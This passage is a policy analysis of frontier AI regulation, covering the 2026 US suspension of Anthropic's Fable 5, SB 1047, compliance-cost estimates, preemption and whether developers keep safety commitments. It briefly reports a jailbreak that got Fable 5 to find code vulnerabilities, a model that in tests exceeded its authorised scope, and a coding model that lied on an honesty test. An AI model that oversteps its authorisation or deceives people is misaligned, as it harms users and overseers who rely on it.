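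Officials had previously used these letters to control transactions with particular buyers, but this order covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth Just Security calls unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the order raises legal questions about whether the government can dictate who may use an AI system. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, which left courts little time to answer them.

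Anthropic complied the same day by disabling both models for everyone because, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The department authorised access for certain trusted partners later in June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic restored access the next day.

The two sides gave different accounts of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but that it understood the concern was a jailbreak of Fable 5, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote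 that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Since the government did not publish its technical evidence, outsiders could not tell whether it had stopped a serious threat or overreacted to ordinary defensive work.

The directive led to a change in the product. In its announcement of the models' return, Anthropic (2026) says it worked closely with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the behaviour in the report. According to The Decoder, it also promised government partners early access to models that advance capabilities in security-sensitive areas. But Anthropic maintained that the blocked behaviour was routine cybersecurity work. If so, the classifier made the model slightly less useful to defenders and barely improved its safety.

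The dispute also shows the limits of testing before release. Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that no tester found a universal jailbreak. The US government still concluded soon after launch that the model needed restricting. Supporters of requiring permission before release can reply that a formal process would have settled in advance what kind of jailbreak was serious enough to block a release. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

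OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. A company that has just seen a rival lose its newest products for nearly three weeks may find such a request hard to refuse. The United States therefore had a formally voluntary testing system, but officials also had a separate power that could put strong pressure on companies to cooperate, and there was no published standard for when they would use it.

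### California's vetoed SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have set a legal standard for releasing frontier AI models. The Legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as some expensive modifications of those models. Developers would have made the first judgement about whether a model could be released, without needing official approval. But it would have been illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

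Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut it down fully. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version under the developer's control. The duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which addressed one fear among open-source developers. Anthropic's quick compliance in June 2026 suggests that a company can meet the shutdown duty for models on its own servers, though it would also have to consider the effects on hospitals or power companies that depend on them.

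Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a violation. A violation that caused injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, could have brought a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the first fine could have reached $10 million.

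In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He said it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and said they needed to be adaptable because the technology was still in its infancy.

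Newsom's objection about small models is sound but incomplete, since it could also support extending the bill to them. It also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later with the same compute threshold. His objection about where models are used is stronger for ordinary uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, than for the harms the bill addressed, because a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a writing assistant.

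The bill never took effect, so its supporters' claims about safety and its opponents' warnings about lost innovation remain predictions. The documented result of the veto is a different law, SB 53, which kept a published framework and protection for whistleblowers but dropped the shutdown requirement, the annual audit and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

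## The case that frontier rules cost more than they deliver

Opponents of California's SB 1047 warned that it would hold back innovation, and people who favour regulatory restraint make the same objection to the milder laws that followed. They argue that these rules impose burdens now in return for a reduction in risk that nobody has measured. They can argue this without believing that frontier AI is harmless.

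The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of regulatory restraint. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce have backed a moratorium on state and local AI rules, according to S&P Global (2025). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, produced the best-known estimate of what state rules could cost.

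Supporters of regulatory restraint worry first about smaller competitors, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. If a developer needed 50 extra staff at $500,000 each and a $3 million audit, it would spend $28 million a year. That is 5.6 per cent of revenue for a company just over SB 53's $500 million threshold, but less than 0.1 per cent for one with $50 billion, which might even welcome the rule.

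Separate state laws could multiply compliance work. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, free-market groups argue that a few states could in effect set standards for the whole country. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, says inconsistent rules burden small businesses most and may lead some services to leave a state (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His example is online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it.

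The losses could also grow over time. A Lawfare article argues that innovation is cumulative, so slower progress now means fewer ideas to build on later. It also argues against calling state laws "experiments", because a law without an expiry date tends to stay on the books whether or not it worked. SB 53 has an annual review of its definitions but no expiry date.

### What compliance costs a frontier developer

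The worry that rules burden small companies disproportionately is weaker for frontier rules than for AI rules in general. SB 53 spares smaller companies most of its duties, so that burden falls mainly on companies that have just become large and must compete with much richer ones.

The patchwork is also smaller than the usual figures suggest. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but these cover all kinds of AI. Only California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety statutes, and these overlap enough for one compliance process to cover most of their duties. The laws could still diverge, for instance if New York wrote further rules or a fourth state defined a safety incident differently.

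There are few independent estimates of what a frontier developer spends on these duties, and the figures that trade groups cite don't measure that spending. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a Common Sense Institute projection that a Colorado law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. That law dealt with algorithmic discrimination, not catastrophic risk, and Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before it was due to take effect.

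CCIA estimates that the federal government would gain $600 billion through 2035 if Congress overrode state AI rules. The smaller part of that, $39 billion, comes from cheaper procurement. CCIA starts with $1.3 trillion of federal spending on professional services over a decade. It multiplies a 15 per cent productivity gain for workers who use AI by an assumed 20 per cent rise in adoption under uniform rules, which gives a 3 per cent saving. The calculation is correct only if adoption rises by 20 percentage points. If 40 per cent of workers already used AI, a 20 per cent increase would add eight points, and the saving would be about $16 billion.

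The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts with a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035, and applies the average federal tax take of 17.3 per cent to the added output each year. But Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, not of overriding state laws. CCIA credits the whole gain to preemption, which assumes that state laws would otherwise cancel all of it. If they delayed a tenth of the gain, the same method would give about $56 billion, and frontier laws would account for only part of that.

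Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had used a similar method and reached a total less than half as large.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Assumed rise in adoption | 20% | 20% |
| Procurement savings | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Growth forecast | Goldman Sachs: 0.4 points a year | Penn Wharton: 1.5% by 2035 |
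| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | Up to $269 billion | About $600 billion |

The revenue figure rose mainly because CCIA changed its arithmetic. In May, it added the same $120 billion of output every year, while in November it let the yearly gain grow to $659 billion by 2035. The correction is reasonable but has nothing to do with state laws. Neither estimate measures how much any state rule has slowed anyone down.

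### Products that reached Europe late

The evidence that regulation delays products is better. Several large companies have withheld AI products from the EU, and they or the regulators named the law responsible.

| Product | Release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 180 countries in May 2023 | July 2023 | The Irish privacy regulator said it had not received enough information |
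| Meta AI assistant | US in September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | The Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU users | Meta cited an "unpredictable" regulatory environment |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | US in October 2024 | From the end of March 2025 | Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |

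These delays were real. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence in American English on Macs from October 2024, but not yet on iPhones. The competition law covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, which supports Apple's explanation. However, the iPhone release came with French, German, Italian and Spanish versions, so translation may explain some of the wait.

A company also has an interest in blaming regulation for a delay that may have several causes. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) groups the reasons organisations abandon AI systems, or never build them, into six categories, including legal and regulatory concerns. That category covers the cost of complying with AI rules, but also fear of liability and a lack of guidance from regulators. Clearer rules could therefore speed up some products that uncertainty is holding back.

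All four delays began before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied in August 2025, and they arose mainly from privacy and competition law. They show that large companies will delay launches in a rich market, but not that requiring risk assessments or incident reports would lead them to do so. Unlike the European cases, the American directive of June 2026 cut off all customers from Anthropic's two newest models for nearly three weeks.

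Italy's suspension of ChatGPT came closest to a forced exit. At the end of March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It said OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, had not informed the people concerned, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access in Italy. The authority then listed the changes it wanted, and the service returned on 28 April.

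By then OpenAI had published an explanation of how it used personal data for training and given Europeans a form to object to that use. People could also ask it to delete inaccurate information about them. Users had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. OpenAI made these modest changes in about four weeks. The authority might have obtained them without suspending the service, but the suspension and the deadline gave OpenAI a strong reason to act quickly.

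In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) measured the short-run effect of Italy's ChatGPT suspension by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing blocks increased. The suspension disrupted work, but many users probably found another way to reach ChatGPT or did without it. A block also protects people less when they can evade it so easily.

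### What the GDPR did to apps and investment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since May 2018, offers the best evidence on broader effects. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of available apps to the law and finds that half as many new apps entered in the following quarters. Using a model of supply and demand, it estimates that the long-run benefit to consumers from apps fell by about a third.

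The loss of new apps matters more than the exits, because many of the apps that left may have had few users, while an app that was never released could have become popular. But the law affected nearly the whole store at once, so the study relies heavily on comparisons over time, and changes in Google's own policies could explain part of the fall.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) used a clearer comparison group, American technology ventures, to measure how investment in European ones changed after the law began to apply in May 2018. Relative to the American ventures, the number of weekly European deals fell by 17.6 per cent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 per cent. The data covered only the first few months under the law, so some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce it.

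There is also direct evidence that the GDPR helped large companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, which raised concentration among suppliers by 17 per cent and increased the relative shares of Google and Facebook. The overall change faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising suppliers.

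These studies support the claim that regulation can reduce entry and favour incumbents, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect would be for frontier AI. The GDPR covers millions of organisations, including very small ones, and restricts the use of personal data that many of their business models depended on. SB 53 covers a handful of developers and leaves them free to train and sell their models. The EU's substantive duties could cost more, but they too fall mainly on companies that can afford to train the largest models. None of the studies estimates the value of the privacy that people gained, so they do not settle whether the GDPR was worthwhile.

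### Foreign rivals and the chance that rules help

The claim about rivals abroad is the hardest to test. A two-month delay might matter a great deal if whoever leads at that moment keeps the lead. Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last, citing a measured performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. A supporter of regulatory restraint can use the same figure, since a country with such a narrow lead could lose it through a short delay. The dispute depends on whether a lead of a few months brings a lasting advantage, which the gap alone can't show.

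The EU's duties also bind Chinese companies that sell models there, and China has its own filing rules, so a company's location matters less than the argument often assumes. A rival would gain mainly in countries without such rules, or by developing models internally.

Some economists think good rules can make companies more innovative. Porter and van der Linde proposed in 1995 that well-designed environmental regulation leads companies to find better methods, and that the savings offset some or all of the cost of complying. In a 2017 review, Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technology.

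That supports a limited reply to the case for restraint. Safety duties may well produce better classifiers and tests, just as pollution limits produced cleaner technology. But developers won't necessarily build better products overall or recover what they spent. A company can save money by wasting less fuel, but a safeguard against biological misuse mostly protects people who are not the developer's customers.

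### Preemption as the remedy

Many supporters of regulatory restraint want Congress to preempt state AI laws, or displace them with federal law. Preemption would remove conflicts between state laws, but its effect on total cost depends on what Congress puts in place of those laws.

In 2025 some Republicans proposed blocking state AI rules and putting almost nothing in their place. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, and Senator Ted Cruz introduced a similar version in the Senate. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), he later tied it to federal broadband funding in a way that probably put states' shares of a $42.5 billion programme at risk. Opponents argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* that the moratorium would also block lawsuits by people injured or defrauded by AI systems. On 1 July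 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Republican lawmakers tried again in November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025). The Institute for Law & AI judged that any new moratorium would realistically need to come with some substantive federal AI policy.

The president then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the broadband money. The order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, points out in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But a lawsuit or the loss of funding can discourage a state from regulating AI. Colorado rewrote its AI law while facing suits from the Justice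 Department and Elon Musk's xAI, before any court had ruled on them.

The administration also opposed a frontier bill from its own party. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by the Republican Doug Fiefia, used thresholds much like California's. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would also have required child protection plans for popular chatbots. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia says he withdrew it. He won a Senate primary in June with 69.5 per cent of the vote and plans to reintroduce the bill.

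### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a 269-page draft that combined federal duties with a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who objected that the draft turned the existing floor into "a federal ceiling". The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills and introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July.

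The bill would not be a light alternative to state law. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the developer:

- Every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, including theft of model weights that injures nobody.
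- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a federally licensed body to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

The middle tier would cover a heavily funded company with few sales, which SB 53's revenue test can miss. Penalties would run up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days, renewable, on a full one. The federal government could not use any other power to restrict a model on those grounds, which would give developers more certainty than they had in June 2026.

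In return, Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in frontier risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the section targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois, though the word "new" could lead to a dispute over whether it covers existing duties. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases. The timing matters because officials would have 180 days to write some of the most important rules.

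On 19 November Trahan released an outline that replaced this clause with floor preemption, under which states could keep stricter laws. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, it would override California's 15-day deadline but not another state's 48-hour deadline. Floor preemption gives up much of the uniformity that industry wants. It could also be hard to apply, since a state law may have a shorter deadline than the federal one but a narrower definition of an incident.

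Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the 3 November midterms, starting in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing and a possible floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan had not released the full revised text by 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The original bill expires with the current Congress in early January unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to introduce a new one. Keith reports that on 1 December Fiefia and Butler both doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year. Any bill would also need Trump's signature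 or enough votes to override his veto.

### What would settle the cost question

Developers could provide the most useful missing figure, which is how much extra they spend because of frontier rules. A company that already tests its models for biological risks should count the added reports, legal review and audits, and any delay they cause in releasing a finished model, but not its whole testing team. An independent body would need to check these figures, since companies that want lighter rules have a reason to overstate them.

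Researchers could test whether the EU's frontier duties delay products by comparing how late a company's models above the 10^25 threshold reach Europe with how late its smaller models do. If the large models arrived 40 days late and the small ones 10, the 30-day difference would be a better estimate of the effect of the extra duties than the full 40 days, because privacy and competition law apply to both groups. Larger models may still arrive later for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

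Even accurate cost estimates would have to be weighed against the harm the rules prevent. Ten developers each spending the $28 million from the earlier example would spend $280 million a year together. With a 2 per cent chance each year of a $50 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year, and the rules would pay for themselves if they cut that chance by 28 per cent, to 1.44 per cent. If the chance were 0.2 per cent, the expected loss would be $100 million a year, and the rules would cost too much even if they prevented every disaster.

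## Do developers keep commitments that nobody enforces?

The case for self-governance depends on companies keeping promises that no regulator can enforce. Some researchers have looked for evidence that companies kept them. Others have graded the promises themselves, because a company can easily keep a promise that requires very little.

### How companies scored on the White House promises

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the 2023 White House commitments. They searched all 16 signatories' public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence on 30 yes-or-no indicators. For instance, a company earned the point for empowering its trust and safety team if its documents identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or real authority. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 per cent. The whole group then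 settled the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places, each with at least 66 per cent. The other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

High scores don't show that the commitments changed how companies behaved. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

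Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero. The average is given as 17 per cent in the paper's abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results section, but only the lower figure is possible because none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds. They did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 per cent, but those that make no such content received the points automatically, and the eight that do make it averaged 84 per cent.

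Scores based on public documents can miss commitments that a company has kept but not publicised. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, so a company could honour the other seven without publishing anything about them. Companies have the most reason to be secretive about how they protect model weights, because a detailed account could help a thief. The 17 per cent score is therefore better evidence of how little companies disclose about security than of how badly they protect their models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, so some disclosure is possible.

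The method can also be too generous, because it takes a company's own account as true and gives credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct works against it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI's score of 83 per cent means that it published evidence for 25 parts of the commitments, which does not establish that it kept 83 per cent of its promises.

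The Seoul commitments are a clearer test because one of them was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, and anyone can check whether a company did. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven published frameworks in March 2025, including a draft from xAI. By November, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories still had none, including all three Chinese companies. So 60 per cent had kept the simplest of the commitments, some of them late. A few of the others may no longer build frontier models, which would make their omission less serious, but Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still do, and neither had published a framework as of June 2026.

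### What the frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a framework achieves little if the document leaves the company free to do as it likes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises its decisions, with the four areas weighted equally. A framework scores zero on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50 per cent on one it covers with important gaps, and 100 per cent on one where its provision is exemplary. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

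In the latest version of the study, Anthropic scores highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scores lowest with 8. The median is 18 per cent, while a company that copied the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54. The gap is widest in risk governance, where the best provisions would score 75 per cent and the median is 20. Banks and airlines have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so immature science doesn't excuse this gap.

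One criterion asks whether the company has a clear policy of stopping development if it can't put the required safeguards in place. No company scored above 50 per cent on it, and the four that reached 50 did so with quite different texts:

- OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its Critical thresholds, but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models, with weaker language about models it had already released.
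- Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous model could release it from the promise.
- xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

The equal scores look generous to xAI, since the word "may" doesn't commit it to anything. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that grading involves judgement and publish their reasoning for all 780 scores so that readers can disagree. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because it is based on the company's May 2025 policy and Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause.

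The low percentages partly reflect a demanding standard, which the researchers call aspirational. They work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They graded only what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do.

### Two scorecards by campaigners

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers promises along with much else, including test results, whistleblower policies and military work. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded only areas within their expertise and chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. It also sent the companies a survey, which xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer.

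No company got more than a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Those views affect the grades. A sixth of the overall score is for "existential safety", where even the best companies got a D+. Without that area, Anthropic would rise to a B-, but the top three would stay in the same order. Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company that disagrees with the institute can therefore lose marks without breaking any promise. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

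The Midas Project, a watchdog that also campaigns on AI safety, tracks whether companies keep the Seoul commitments. In a press release reposted by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), it said that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully met them. This test is strict, because a company that published on time but left out one required element fails just as one that published nothing does. The project's grades also combine the quality of a company's published policy with evidence of whether the company follows it, so a poor grade could mean that the policy is weak or that the company isn't following it.

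| Company | White House promises with public evidence (Wang and colleagues) | Quality of safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall safety grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
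| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

Google and Microsoft published evidence for about three-quarters of the White House promises, yet their frameworks score 20 per cent or less. The most likely reason is that those promises were easier to meet. All three assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or near the top, but the assessments are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence to grade frameworks.

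### When companies held models back

These scores mostly describe documents. Model release decisions are a harder test, because keeping a promise can then cost a company a lot of money. Three decisions in 2026 look like successes for self-governance.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had found thousands of these flaws, in virtually every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks for less than $50 a run. Anthropic waited until June to release Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, to the public. It gave up sales by waiting, though no law required the delay.

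Anthropic's written pledge to pause is a poor explanation for this restraint, because the company had removed it from its policy in February. Anthropic may have acted out of concern for the public, but it also had strong selfish reasons. If criminals had used Mythos to shut down hospitals, the company would have faced lawsuits and probably government control. A limited release also let selected organisations repair their software first and brought the company a lot of attention. Supporters of self-governance can fairly say that a company behaved responsibly without a rule, but this is evidence about its managers' judgement. It doesn't show that their promises would bind them if that judgement changed.

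OpenAI's treatment of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, fits its written rules more closely. In *Path to Astra*, the company announced on 1 September that the model was its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level. Reuters reported in August that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. OpenAI then limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

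The framework probably influenced this decision, since OpenAI used its own category and the matching kind of safeguard. But keeping the promise required fairly little sacrifice. Most customers have no need for advanced hacking tools, and OpenAI began releasing the rest of the model two days after the announcement. OpenAI also judged for itself whether the safeguards were sufficient. The government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, so OpenAI had good reason to restrict the same kind of ability before officials did.

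Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up more here than in either of the other two decisions, but this one is hard to trace to a written rule. A model could exceed its instructions without reaching a threshold in any of the three areas that OpenAI's framework tracked when METR reviewed it. OpenAI had also just paused training after incidents with its agents, so another incident would have been especially damaging. An agent that does things its user hasn't authorised is also a bad product, so OpenAI had a reason to hold the model back even without a safety framework.

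### When the written rule gave way

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three releases that its author, Gallagher, believes went against the developer's own framework. She writes for the Midas Project, so she is a critic, but her argument relies largely on the companies' published rules and statements.

| Release | The company's rule | What happened | The company's explanation |
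|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No deployment if a model lies more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK | xAI released it a week after publishing the rule, with a score of 71.9% | The rule did not apply to a model designed for coding |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | A model rated High for cybersecurity needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour | OpenAI's safety report conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule was meant only for models that can also act autonomously for long periods |
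| Google's updated Deep Think, February 2026 | New evaluations after "a material increase in performance" | It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Google pointed to the older model's evaluations | The earlier evaluations applied, and Google had also run additional ones |

The xAI case is the closest to a clear breach, because both the limit and the result were numbers. An exemption for coding models might be reasonable, but xAI should have written it into the framework before needing it. Gallagher adds that a dishonest model may be more dangerous as a coding agent, since it can take actions on a computer as well as talk.

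The OpenAI dispute is about what a sentence means. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the rule was clear and that OpenAI had broken it. OpenAI said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so under its reading the safeguards depended on a test it could not properly run. No independent body could settle the disagreement before the release. Google's case is less certain because outsiders don't know exactly which model users had. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher thinks this suggests that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

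xAI had also released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (another name for a system card), despite promising to share its test results. Only a draft of its framework existed at the time. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded cyber thresholds in that draft, and xAI removed them from the final version a month later.

Each company had a product ready to sell, so speed is the obvious motive in all these cases. xAI looks worst partly because it set a number that anyone could compare with the result. Counting proven violations would therefore favour the companies with the vaguest rules, which could discourage people who write frameworks from being specific.

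### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, linked each level of model capability to a set of safeguards. In it, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

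The Future of Life Institute describes the change in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a retreat from pausing unilaterally to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do. The policy now has a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports with outside review, recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix of commitments relating to competitors.

Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and later joined the company, gave a different reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", Gallagher reports. If a test result can stop the company's main business, the staff who interpret that result have a strong reason to find the model safe. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic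 made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

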